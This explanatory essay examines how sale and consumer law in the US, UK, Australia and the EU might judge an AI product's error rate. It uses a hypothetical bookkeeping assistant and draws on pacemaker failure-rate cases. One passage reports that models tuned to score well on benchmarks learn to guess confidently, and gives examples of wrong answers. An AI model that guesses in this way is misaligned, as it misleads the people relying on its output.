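# What reliability level would make a probabilistic AI system fit for purpose

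## Error rates and the legal idea of fitness for purpose

Fitness for purpose is a rule of sale and consumer law that requires a business to supply products that do the job people buy them for. The rule is deliberately general. It covers ovens, heating systems and dive watches, and the statutes behind it set no acceptable failure rate. Buyers hardly need one for many products, such as ovens, which either heat or do not.

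Many AI products are hard to classify as working or broken because they are probabilistic, meaning that their outputs are right only some of the time and may differ when somebody repeats the same request. Their makers can measure the error rate and usually reduce it, but seldom to zero. How high an error rate the law would allow is an open question.

A hypothetical company sells small shops a subscription to a bookkeeping assistant. In each shop, the assistant reads and files 40 invoices a week and gets 2% of them wrong, or slightly less than one a week. An error is an entry that does not match the invoice or is in the wrong account. These errors injure no one, but they take up the shopkeeper's time and occasionally lose the shop money.

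### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are small pieces of text. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a component called the decoder picks one, often by a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one such draw can change what an agent does, because an agent's text triggers actions such as a database search. A different word can lead to a different action, which brings back different information and changes the next step. In the paper's example, a customer support agent given the same message might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third.

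A language model can give different answers to the same request even with its randomness setting at zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Both are true, so variation between answers does not by itself mean that any of them is wrong.

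The cause was the load on the server. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, changes the order of addition. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model chooses. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. This method was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same batch effect more than a year later, in live services as well as offline tests.

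So the seller could probably make the bookkeeping assistant much more repeatable, but that would not make its answers correct. If an assistant always gives the same answer for the same invoice, it will repeat any mistake it makes on that invoice.

### Why errors survive testing

An ordinary accounting program that rounds sales tax wrongly on certain amounts makes the same error every time it processes those amounts. A programmer can reproduce the error, find the line of code responsible, change it and check that the error is gone. Some conventional bugs appear only intermittently, for example because they depend on timing, but even those have a cause in the code that somebody can remove.

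A trained model has no such line. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain its errors statistically. They compare two tasks, producing a correct statement and judging whether a given statement is correct. Producing one is in a sense harder, because it means implicitly rejecting all the wrong candidates. From this they derive a lower limit for a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns the patterns of a large body of text:

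error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when judging

The full result subtracts some correction terms, which are small in the cases that matter. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the limit can be estimated from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

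Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well on them end up with a model that guesses. The team asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

A bookkeeping assistant mostly works from documents it is given, so the result about birthdays is only loosely relevant to it. But models also make reading errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

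Errors are still not strictly inevitable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, as Kalai and colleagues point out. An assistant that returned every doubtful invoice to the shopkeeper might make very few errors, but it would leave her some of the work she is paying to avoid.

### What counts as one error

An error rate is the share of outputs or tasks of a stated kind that are wrong under stated conditions. Calculating it requires first choosing a unit of failure, which could be a wrong answer, a failed task, a failed month of service or an injury.

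The bookkeeping assistant has an error rate of 2% per invoice. Each invoice has several details (date, amount, tax, account), so the rate per detail is lower. The share of weeks with at least one wrong invoice is much higher. The rate might be close to zero for typed invoices from regular suppliers and well above 2% for handwritten receipts. It is also lower if only the mistakes that change the shop's tax bill are counted. All of these figures can be true of the same software in the same month, and a seller and an unhappy customer will tend to pick different ones.

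Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence stops applying when the seller changes the model, the instructions or the connected tools. They also insist that failure counts should not be treated as rates. Two hundred complaints about misfiled invoices amount to 2% of the total if the assistant filed ten thousand invoices, but 0.002% if it filed ten million. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a human, which might surprise a customer.

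Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly across repeats, users and conditions, so it covers more than the error rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits it into four parts: consistency when a task is repeated, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures get). The paper's measure of consistent outcomes can distinguish between systems with the same error rate. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. An assistant that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an error rate of 20%, as does one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36.

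For most shops the first system is easier to manage, because the owner learns that it cannot read handwriting and files those receipts herself. It is useless to a shop whose suppliers all write by hand. The 20% figure is accurate in both cases, but neither owner can tell from it whether the system will work for her shop.

### What the quality rules are for

Buyers often cannot judge a product before paying for it, and they rarely have much power to bargain over the terms. Quality rules set a minimum standard for the sale. In the United States, that standard takes the form of implied warranties, which are promises that become part of a sale even if nobody states them. In its warranty manual for businesses, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) traces them to the principle of "fair value for money spent".

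The basic implied warranty is merchantability, a merchant's promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. In the manual's example, a shop that sells an oven promises that it will bake food at the temperatures the buyer selects. Fitness for a particular purpose is narrower. It applies when the buyer makes a specific need known and relies on the seller's advice. If a customer asks for a washing machine that can take 15 pounds of laundry and the dealer recommends one that can take only 10, the dealer is in breach even if the machine is otherwise good.

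This second promise differs little from an express one. Brain (2020), in *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose*, imagines a diver buying a watch. If the shop owner volunteers that the watch is watertight to 200 feet, he has given an express warranty. If the diver first says she needs 200 feet and he hands her the same watch, she has a warranty of fitness, which the contract can exclude. Brain calls the distinction nonsense and would abolish the fitness warranty. It remains law, though, and if courts apply these rules to software subscriptions at all, subscribers to the bookkeeping assistant could have either kind of claim. A seller who advertises 99% accuracy has probably made an express promise and broken it. A shopkeeper who tells the seller she needs books good enough for her tax return, and follows the seller's recommendation, may have a fitness claim.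 One who simply signs up has to rely on the warranty of merchantability.

The British counterpart of merchantability is satisfactory quality, and the Australian one is acceptable quality. Sellers cannot contract out of these protections when they sell to consumers, and Australian lawyers call them consumer guarantees. But in most American states, a seller who gives no written warranty can disclaim the implied warranties by selling "as is".

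Small businesses in Australia are often protected by consumer law when they buy AI products. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf AI chatbot. The consumer guarantees apply because the purchase falls under the $100,000 limit. If the chatbot misleads the business's customers, the business is liable to them, but it can seek a remedy from its supplier if the malfunction breached the guarantee of fitness for purpose.

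The buyer therefore claims against the seller, however many companies helped make the product. The buyer has to show that a malfunction occurred, but not what caused it. A seller who pays out can recover the cost from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was at fault. For a minor failure, the seller chooses whether to repair, replace or refund the product, or to perform a service again. For a major failure, the buyer chooses whether to return the goods or cancel the service and get money back, or to keep the product and claim the drop in value. The buyer can also seek compensation for resulting losses. Several minor failures count as a major one if together they would have deterred a reasonable buyer, a rule that could matter a good deal for a product with small, frequent faults.

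### Quality, safety and care

A shopkeeper whose AI assistant misfiles invoices might make three complaints that a lawyer would treat as separate claims: that the assistant is no good, that it is a danger to her business, and that somebody built it carelessly.

For goods, the quality test is whether the product was good enough, regardless of the seller's efforts. An oven that does not heat breaches the warranty even if the shop was careful. For services, the supplier's efforts can also matter, because one of the Australian guarantees is that the supplier uses due care and skill. The Australian Treasury concedes that it is often unclear whether an AI product is a good or a service.

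Product liability law covers whether a product was safe enough. It mainly concerns injury, and claims are usually against the manufacturer. Under Australian law, goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people generally have a right to expect. According to the FTC, American sellers cannot escape this liability by selling goods "as is". European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive on product liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Strict liability in English law is narrower still, typically covering AI only inside a tangible product and excluding pure software, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A misfiled invoice injures nobody, so product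 liability law is of little use to the shop.

Whether the seller or developer was careful enough is a matter of negligence. SCL describes a non-binding legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It treats contract as the main way of allocating AI risk and negligence as the likely route where no contract helps. Developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, but developers of the general models underneath are less exposed when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee. The shop has a contract with the seller, so on this view its complaint would start with that contract, and negligence would matter mainly against companies it has no contract with, such as the developer of the underlying model.

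A company may test its assistant thoroughly, publish the results, and still sell a product too inaccurate to be worth having. Another may do no testing and sell a good product by luck. Evidence of thorough testing helps the first company against a negligence claim, but much less against a buyer's claim that the product was not good enough.

### An expectation and a rate

Quality rules depend on what a buyer could reasonably expect. People know roughly what to expect from an oven, but early buyers of AI products often have no clear reference point, as the Australian Treasury heard in its consultation, and their expectations are still changing. The Treasury expects this uncertainty to shrink as markets mature and courts decide cases, which is plausible but does little to resolve complaints made now.

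Engineers can report that the shopkeeper's bookkeeping assistant gets 2% of invoices wrong, on invoices of a stated kind, in a test of a stated design. They cannot settle whether that is a tolerable flaw, like an oven that runs slightly hot, or a serious one, like an oven that stays cold one day in fifty. A single misfiled invoice proves little, since a customer could find one in almost any such product and in the work of most human bookkeepers. The usual remedies also fit badly. Some respondents to the Australian review doubted that supplying a service again makes sense when the fault may lie in the algorithm, and a new copy of the same assistant would have the same 2% error rate. A court would have to judge the rate itself and decide how many wrong invoices a reasonable shopkeeper should have expected when she signed up.

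## What the statutes require and what they leave open

No general sale or consumer law in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or the European Union contains a figure that a judge could compare with the bookkeeping assistant's 2% error rate. These laws list factors for the judge to consider, such as the price, the seller's description and what is normal for similar products. The judge could take an error rate into account under many of these factors. But the laws differ in what they compare the product with, so the same assistant could be good enough in one country and not in another.

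Legal protection also depends on who the buyer is. American merchantability rules cover business buyers, and the Australian guarantees often do too. The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* protects only individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, and EU consumer law is similar. Both would fully protect a private customer who bought an assistant to file household bills. A British shopkeeper who bought the same assistant would have to rely on older statutes, which apply much the same quality test to goods but let a business seller exclude it from a contract with another business where that is reasonable.

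### The standard of the trade

The American rule is section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has enacted. The Maine Legislature's *§2-314. Implied warranty* requires goods to "pass without objection in the trade under the contract description", to be fit for their ordinary purposes, and to be of even kind, quality and quantity, within the variations the agreement permits. Fungible goods, such as wheat, must also be of fair average quality.

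The rule on fungible goods comes closest to a failure rate. Under the official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the section, fair average goods are in the middle belt of quality for the trade. A load can include a fair percentage of the lowest grade and still be merchantable, but it can't consist entirely of that grade. The drafters were thinking of crops, and a court might well refuse to apply the rule to software. If a court did treat a year's invoice entries the same way, it would ask whether a 2% error rate was near the middle of what bookkeeping assistants achieve or close to the worst.

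That comparison requires knowing the trade's usual error rate, and that rate can itself be too high. If every assistant on the market misfiled one invoice in five, no other seller would object to one that did the same. But an assistant has to meet all the conditions, so this one would still have to be fit for ordinary bookkeeping, and a shopkeeper who had to recheck every entry could argue that it was not. The trade standard is therefore more useful for challenging an assistant that is much worse than its rivals than for defending one that matches them.

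The even-quality condition concerns variation in results more than their average. An assistant that got 1% of invoices wrong in most weeks and 15% in a few would look uneven, even if its yearly average was respectable. But the drafters caution that trade custom often permits substantial variation. They also call the price an "excellent index" of the seller's obligation when the intended quality is in doubt. A shop that pays $500 a month can expect fewer errors than one that pays $10, but the Code has no formula for converting a price into an error rate.

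Section 2-315 requires goods to be fit for the particular purpose that the seller had reason to know about. The British and Australian equivalents require them to be *reasonably* fit. The word "reasonably" leaves more room for an occasional error, although an American court probably would not read "fit" as "perfect".

### The reasonable person and ordinary bugs

British law judges quality by the standard of a reasonable person rather than that of the trade. Under section 34 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, the quality of digital content is satisfactory if a reasonable person would consider it so, given the description, the price and other relevant circumstances, including advertising. Quality includes fitness for all the purposes for which content of that kind is usually supplied, freedom from minor defects, safety and durability. Section 9 sets the same test for goods in almost the same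 words.

"All the purposes" is a demanding standard. If people usually buy bookkeeping assistants for both typed and handwritten bills, one that cannot read handwriting may be unsatisfactory even if its overall error rate is low. The standard is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose usual purposes have no clear limit.

The government's explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* allow for minor defects in some digital content. A reasonable person might expect a simple music file to have none, so a track that stops before the end is not of satisfactory quality. But "it is the norm to encounter some bugs" in a complex game or program on release, so a reasonable person might not expect it to be perfect. The notes add that people can expect less of a 69p app than of one costing £5.99.

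The passage about bugs only partly supports sellers of AI assistants. It concerns software on release, when buyers put up with early faults that updates will remove, whereas a 2% error rate may last as long as the product is on sale. The passage also doesn't specify how many bugs are normal, and the notes are an aid to reading the Act, without the force of law.

Section 39 affects what counts as one failure. It covers digital content that works by exchanging data with the seller's servers, as an online assistant does, and applies the quality rules to everything transmitted to the customer "on each occasion". A single wrong entry seems unlikely to be a breach by itself, although it could be on a literal reading, which would require each filed bill to be satisfactory in its own right. According to the explanatory notes, the section keeps the quality rules in force for as long as the customer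 has access, and the examples given are online games and music streaming. A reasonable person who expects occasional errors from the service as a whole must also expect that any given entry could be one of them.

### The buyer who knows the error rate

The hypothetical buyer in Australian law is better informed. Section 54 of the Australian Consumer Law lists the familiar qualities, including fitness for common purposes, freedom from defects, safety and durability. According to the Tasmanian Legal Handbook's *Goods Must be of Acceptable Quality*, goods must have these qualities to the degree that a reasonable consumer "fully acquainted" with their condition, including hidden defects, would find acceptable. The court also considers the nature of the goods, their price and what the seller or manufacturer said about them.

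An error rate is a hidden defect because a customer cannot see it in a demonstration and may need months of use to estimate it. Under section 54, the court has to decide whether a shopkeeper would have found the assistant acceptable at the price if she had known when she signed up that it would misfile 2% of her invoices. A seller therefore gains nothing by withholding a bad test result.

The test also partly avoids the problem that early buyers have no clear idea what to expect from AI, because the imaginary buyer knows the product thoroughly. She still needs something to compare a 2% error rate with, such as the rate for a human bookkeeper or a rival product. Section 54 does not provide a benchmark, so the parties would have to bring evidence of one.

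### What is normal for the type of product

EU Directive 2019/770 covers digital content and digital services. Under Article 7, the product must match its description in the contract and be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known and the trader accepted. Article 8 adds an objective standard. The product must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use products of the same type, and must have the qualities and performance features that are normal for that type and that the consumer can reasonably expect. Member states put these rules into national law, as Ireland did in the *Consumer Rights Act 2022*, which requires traders to supply digital content and digital services that conform to the contract.

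Article 8 requires courts judging fitness to take account of technical standards or, where there are none, industry codes of conduct. This is the most direct way for a numerical threshold to become part of any of these tests. If a standards body set a maximum error rate for software that reads bills, a court would have to consider that rate but could still decide that consumers were entitled to a lower one.

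A trader who sells a subscription must also keep the product in conformity for the whole term. An update that raised the error rate from 2% to 5% in the seventh month could be a breach even if the product conformed at the start. Section 40 of the British Act similarly applies the quality test to digital content after the trader has modified it.

Much depends on how a court defines the type. An assistant that misfiles 2% of bills may be normal among AI assistants but look poor beside all bookkeeping software, including ordinary programs that put each bill where the user tells them to. The same choice arises under the American words "contract description" and the British words "of that kind". The seller can influence it through advertising. A product advertised as automatic bookkeeping invites a stricter comparison than one advertised as a tool that drafts entries for the customer to check.

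### Goods, digital content or a service

An online assistant is hard to classify as either digital content or a service. The customer pays monthly, the model runs on the seller's servers, and she receives little except text and data. The classification matters because the tests for services can depend on how careful the supplier was, and a careful supplier's assistant may still have a 2% error rate. EU law largely avoids the problem by applying one set of conformity rules to both digital content and digital services.

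The contrast between services and digital content is sharpest in Britain. Section 49 requires a supplier of services to use reasonable care and skill, and a supplier who had tested the assistant properly might meet that duty even if the assistant was often wrong. Section 50 would at least bind the supplier to any accuracy figure the customer took into account when signing up. For digital content, the quality test applies however careful the seller was.

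The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* made digital content a separate category because it was unclear whether digital products were goods, services or something else. The Act's explanatory notes describe a research paper for the government that found this uncertainty and recommended treating digital products exactly like physical goods as far as possible. The notes place cloud software in the new category because some data always reaches the customer's device. An AI subscription is therefore probably digital content, and any human support that comes with it is a service, since one contract can include both. If the digital content is of poor quality, the customer can ask for a repair or replacement and, if that fails, for some or all of her money back. But she cannot treat the contract as at an end, as she sometimes could if a service was badly performed.

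Australian law treats a product as either goods or a service, but not both. The guarantee of acceptable quality in section 54 covers only goods. A supplier of services must use due care and skill under section 60. Under section 61, the service must also be reasonably fit for any purpose the customer has made known, and of a quality that might reasonably be expected to achieve the result the customer wants. The purpose can be made known by implication, so someone who subscribes to a bookkeeping assistant would hardly need to state it. A subscriber to a service can therefore still complain about results, but cannot rely on section 54's test of what a fully informed buyer would find acceptable.

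The leading Australian case is *ACCC v Valve* (2016). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Valve, which runs the online computer game shop Steam, for telling customers they had no right to refunds. According to the Australian Treasury, the judgment confirmed that software supplied online counts as goods even though it is intangible, but some of what comes with it, such as data that a computer cannot execute, may not.

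*Valve* is more useful to a buyer who installs an AI model on her own machine than to one who uses it online. Steam customers download games and run them on their own computers, whereas a subscriber to an AI assistant may download almost nothing and receives mostly non-executable data. The Treasury thinks that a security system with online video storage would most likely count as goods overall, but most AI subscriptions don't include a camera or other device that would support the same conclusion. The Treasury also concedes that many consumers and businesses can't sort a digital product into its components.

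In the United States, the UCC's implied warranties cover only goods. Courts have often applied them to software sold on a disk, but access to a program on someone else's server looks more like a service.

In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, two subscribers sued the AI company Anthropic over advertisements that promised "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max plans than on the cheaper Pro plan. The case concerns usage limits rather than accuracy. Anthropic argued, among other defences, that a Max subscription is neither a good nor a service under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits deceptive advertising. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument on 6 November 2026.

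The ruling makes it harder for an AI company to claim that its subscriptions fall outside consumer law altogether. It does not bring them under the UCC's implied warranties, because the UCC, unlike the Californian Act, does not cover services. The court dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under the Act, with permission to amend it, because he had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes. A business user, such as a shopkeeper complaining about a bookkeeping assistant, would face the same obstacle.

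### "May make mistakes" and "as is"

Suppose the assistant displays the warning "This assistant may make mistakes", as many AI products do, and its terms of service include the words "as is". The "as is" clause is an attempt to remove the legal standard, while the warning leaves the standard in place and can only lower what buyers reasonably expect.

Under section 2-316 of the UCC, as enacted in Massachusetts, words like "as is" exclude all implied warranties unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. A seller who uses other wording to exclude the implied warranty of merchantability must mention merchantability by name, and the exclusion must be conspicuous if the contract is written. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains that a buyer who accepts goods "as is" takes the entire risk as to their quality. The buyer then has no implied warranty, whether the system's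 error rate is 2% or 20%. But a seller who also promises 99% accuracy remains bound by that promise, because a disclaimer has no effect where it contradicts an express warranty.

The bare warning does much less in American law. It probably excludes no warranty, because it does not mention merchantability or make plain that there is no warranty. It may become part of the contract description, in which case the product has to be acceptable as an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, but a court would probably have judged the product on that basis anyway. The drafters add that words too weak to exclude a warranty may still affect whether one arose, for example by casting doubt on whether the buyer relied on the seller's judgment.

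Some American jurisdictions are stricter. The D.C. Council's *Limitation of exclusion or modification of warranties consumers* bars sellers of consumer goods or services from enforcing a disclaimer of the implied warranties, except for "particular defects and limitations" that the seller notes conspicuously in writing at the time of sale. A notice that an AI system "misfiles about one bill in fifty, and more when they are handwritten" identifies a particular limitation, whereas "may make mistakes" hardly does.

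The position in Britain and Australia is similar. Section 47 of the British Act and section 64 of the Australian law stop sellers from contracting out of their statutory obligations, though a buyer cannot complain about a defect that the seller specifically drew to her attention before the contract. A general warning is unlikely to be specific enough, but a stated error rate of one bill in fifty probably is. If so, it would protect the seller against a complaint if the assistant gets 2% of bills wrong, but not if it gets 5% wrong. If an Australian court classed the assistant as a service, the warning would instead be evidence that it was unreasonable to rely on the supplier's skill.

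In Australia, a seller may also limit a business buyer's remedy if people do not ordinarily buy the product for personal or household use and the limit is fair and reasonable. For example, the seller may only have to supply a service again or pay for someone else to supply it. A shopkeeper who proves that a specialist bookkeeping tool was not good enough might receive only another month of the same tool.

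A free trial can serve as disclosure. British buyers cannot complain about a defect that a reasonable examination of a trial version would have made apparent, and American law has a comparable rule for buyers who examine the goods. If an assistant handles 40 invoices a week for a shopkeeper and makes errors at random in 2% of them, she has about a 45% chance of seeing no errors in a one-week trial and a 4% chance in a four-week trial. A month's trial would therefore almost certainly show her that the assistant makes mistakes. But she would expect only about three errors in 160 invoices, which is too few to tell whether the true rate was 1% or 4%. A short trial therefore does not make the defect apparent if the error rate itself is what makes the product unsatisfactory.

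The EU rule is the strictest on sellers. Under Article 8(5) of the directive, a product may fall below the objective standard only if the trader specifically informed the consumer that a particular characteristic departed from it, and the consumer expressly and separately accepted that departure when making the contract. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen meets neither condition, and neither does an "as is" clause among the general terms. A separate box to tick beside a clear statement of the error rate might be enough. Sellers could also argue that everybody knows AI products make mistakes, so errors are normal for the type and there is no departure to accept. That would establish that some errors are normal, but the parties would still dispute how many.

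*Kahn* suggests how courts may treat a qualification that is hard to find. The multipliers applied to each five-hour session, while separate weekly limits rose by less. By the plaintiffs' calculation for one Claude model, the $200 plan gave six times as much weekly usage as Pro, and the $100 plan gave 3.5 times as much. The sales page had an asterisk after "more usage", but the court noted that customers had to follow two hyperlinks to reach the explanation that the figures applied per session. It found that customers who pay by the month could plausibly have understood the promise to cover the month.

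Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026) reports that the court allowed claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to proceed, along with the other plaintiff's claim under the Californian Act, but dismissed claims under two other state laws on unfair business practices and false advertising. At this early stage, the court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) points out that the ruling does not establish that the advertising was misleading. Even so, a company that advertised "99% accurate" and explained two clicks away that the figure applied only to typed bills would be taking a similar risk.

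### Principles or specific rules

In its October 2025 review, the Australian Treasury considered whether AI called for more precise consumer law. Its main finding was that the existing principles are generally well adapted to AI products. It identified the line between goods and services as a barrier and suggested better guidance and a clearer definition of goods. It also found the existing remedies and manufacturers' defences broadly appropriate, though they needed some clarification for software. It concluded that the ACCC did not need new powers to deal with AI, and that Australian consumers had protections similar to, or in some cases better than, those in the EU, the UK and Singapore.

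Some respondents worried that hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce, would put small firms off using AI, because a business can break the Australian ban on misleading conduct without being at fault. The Treasury replied that hallucinations did not justify reopening the ban, and that businesses must make sure the technology they use is fit for purpose. The Treasury does not explain how many customers the chatbot in its small-business example may mislead before the supplier breaches the guarantee of fitness for purpose.

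The Treasury's second example is a vacuum cleaner that takes spoken commands. Shortly after purchase, it fails to change direction and damages some furniture. The Treasury concludes that an Australian buyer could seek a remedy for a breach of acceptable quality, and would be entitled to at least a repair unless the failure was major. Again, it does not consider whether the machine collides with furniture every day or once in a thousand uses. The rate matters because a single collision, which may be good evidence of a defect in a conventional machine, is little evidence of one in a machine that everybody expects to make an occasional mistake.

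The Treasury accepts that broad principles are harder to apply to AI than to familiar products. It mentions early buyers' lack of a clear reference point, products whose results depend partly on the user's input, and products that adapt to the user over time. It argues that detailed rules would be clear at first but then fall behind the market, and it expects court decisions to provide clarity instead. This is a reasonable argument against writing "98% of invoices" into a statute. A figure that was demanding when Parliament chose it could be far too lenient a few years later, and no single figure would suit both invoices and chatbots.

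The weak point is the shortage of court decisions. The Treasury describes the case law on some parts of the Australian Consumer Law as sparse, and few people will sue over a cheap subscription that misfiles one bill a week. In a 2023 survey the Treasury cites, 31% of consumers who had recently had a problem and taken action had not yet had it resolved. The government is planning reforms that would make it unlawful for businesses to refuse a remedy they owe. Regulators could then bring cases themselves, which would probably add more to the case law than waiting for individual buyers to sue.

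Some respondents wanted specific rules for software, including guarantees about how long a seller must provide updates and whether products work together. Consumer advocates stressed that products need updates to stay fit for purpose. Other respondents proposed a new legal category of digital products, often modelled on the British Act. The Treasury left software guarantees outside its review. It rejected the new category on the grounds that only a demonstrable failure of the present law could justify such a structural change, and it had found no evidence of one. It preferred to add digital products to the definition of goods.

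The advocates have a good case on classification. A British consumer who subscribes to an AI assistant knows fairly well which quality test applies, while an Australian consumer does not. But the British test still depends on what a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, so the new category did not settle how many errors are too many. None of the proposals the Treasury describes would have settled it either. Australian ministers can already set mandatory standards for consumer goods, including tests that a product must pass, but those standards are about safety and don't cover errors such as misfiling a bill.

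## Court decisions on products that fail at a known rate

The most detailed court decisions about failure rates concern physical products: pacemakers, artificial hips, a painkiller and cars. In each case the judges had some idea how often the product failed and had to decide whether that was too often. They compared the product with alternatives the buyer could have had, rather than setting an acceptable percentage. The result depended largely on whether the claimant could prove an unusual risk.

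The Australian decisions are closer to a shopkeeper's claim about misfiled invoices because they apply a quality test, while the European and British decisions apply a safety test. But the British hip implant cases contain the fullest discussion of how to compare two failure rates.

### A pacemaker that never failed

In July 1999, doctors in Geelong, Australia, gave Kevin Courtney a pacemaker. In June 2000, the national regulator issued a hazard alert for pacemakers from the same production run, because some of their batteries were running down early and the devices then stopped. Courtney had his removed on his doctor's advice. Tests before and after the operation showed that it was working normally and had more than five years of battery life left. On behalf of himself and about 600 other patients, he sued Medtel, the Australian distributor, which the law treated as the manufacturer.

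Justice Sackville, the trial judge in the Federal Court of Australia case *Courtney v Medtel Pty Limited* (2003), traced the problem to a type of solder that left a white residue, which could trap contaminants. Thin branches of metal could then grow across the 1.27-millimetre gap between the battery connections and cause a short circuit, which drained the battery.

The alert covered 1,048 pacemakers in Australia. The American manufacturer got 581 of them back and found the metal growths in 58, which is 5.5% of the total and 10% of those returned. Worldwide, it found the growths in 315 of 9,966 pacemakers, or 3.2%. The judge treated these figures as minimums because the manufacturer knew little about the pacemakers that were never returned and had not opened returned ones that seemed to work.

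Any pacemaker can fail unexpectedly. A heart specialist estimated the background rate, meaning the normal failure rate for pacemakers, at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. His estimate was partly a guess and covered failures from every cause, so it is hard to say exactly how many times riskier the affected pacemakers were. The judge called the evidence on the background rate meagre but had no doubt that the solder had made the risk substantially greater.

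Medtel's barrister argued that the case depended on "whether a risk of being defective is, itself, a defect". He said that a failure rate describes a group, but Courtney had received one pacemaker, which worked. Assigning it a share of the group's failures, he argued, misused statistics. He also warned that manufacturers would be less frank about possible faults if every hazard alert made them liable to everyone it covered.

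Justice Sackville agreed that people can measure a failure rate only by observing a group, and that a hazard alert should not by itself create liability. He also found that Courtney's pacemaker would probably never have failed early. But the solder was in Courtney's pacemaker and made that device riskier. His doctor decided what to do about that one pacemaker by considering the risk that it would fail. Neither patients nor heart specialists would expect a manufacturer to use materials that made a pacemaker substantially more likely to fail than "readily available alternatives". Every pacemaker made with the solder was therefore unmerchantable, whether or not it ever failed. Courtney received A$9,988.20, most of it for the pain and discomfort of the operation.

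By the same reasoning, a patient whose pacemaker stopped early still had to show that the solder was responsible, because it might have failed from the ordinary risk that all pacemakers carry. Courtney's lawyers accepted that a random failure was no breach. Whether a pacemaker was of merchantable quality therefore did not depend on whether it failed.

Medtel also pointed out that patients knew pacemakers could fail. Courtney had read a brochure that said they usually lasted two to ten years. The judge replied that this general awareness did not cover the extra risk from the solder, which nobody had told patients about. A company whose AI assistant made far more errors than rival assistants could expect a similar reply if it relied on a notice that the assistant "may make mistakes".

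### What a group's failure rate proves about one device

Medtel appealed and lost in *Medtel Pty Limited v Courtney* (2003), but the Federal Court of Australia's judges disagreed about how much statistics mattered. Justice Branson, with Justice Jacobson agreeing, wrote that one could tell nothing about the quality of a particular pacemaker from a 2% chance of early failure across its type. Courtney won because his own pacemaker had a physical feature, the solder, that raised its risk. Justice Moore gave more weight to the uncertainty at the time surgeons removed the pacemaker, when neither the doctors nor the manufacturer could predict whether it would fail. He saw no reason to deny Courtney compensation just because the facts later turned out well.

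The judges also discussed a hypothetical grocer who buys a case of 100 cartons of yoghurt, three of which contain arsenic. Nobody can tell which three. Medtel's barrister conceded that the case as a whole was unmerchantable, but argued that it would be absurd to say the same of a carton that a customer had eaten without harm. Justice Branson did not think it absurd, because a carton with a slight but appreciable chance of containing a deadly poison was not as fit to eat as the customer could reasonably expect. This is hard to reconcile with her remark about the 2% risk, because 97 of the cartons have no physical defect and are unfit only because they came from a case with three poisoned ones.

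American courts have split over similar claims. Justice Sackville mentioned decisions in Wisconsin and California refusing damages for heart devices with a high risk of failure that had not yet malfunctioned. Courts in Hawaii and the federal Third Circuit had accepted that such a device could be defective. He found no consistent pattern, partly because some decisions depended on what had caused the patient's loss.

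In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case on pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU Court of Justice went further than the Australian majority. Justice Andrews described the case in the High Court of Justice's *Colin Gee and others v DePuy International Limited* (2018). Some devices in each product group had a fault, and the pacemakers were 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal. Again, nobody could check a device while it was inside a patient. German health insurers sued to recover costs connected with their insured patients' devices, and the manufacturer argued that they must prove that each particular device had the fault. The EU court held instead that once a court had found a potential defect in a product group, it could treat every device in that group as defective.

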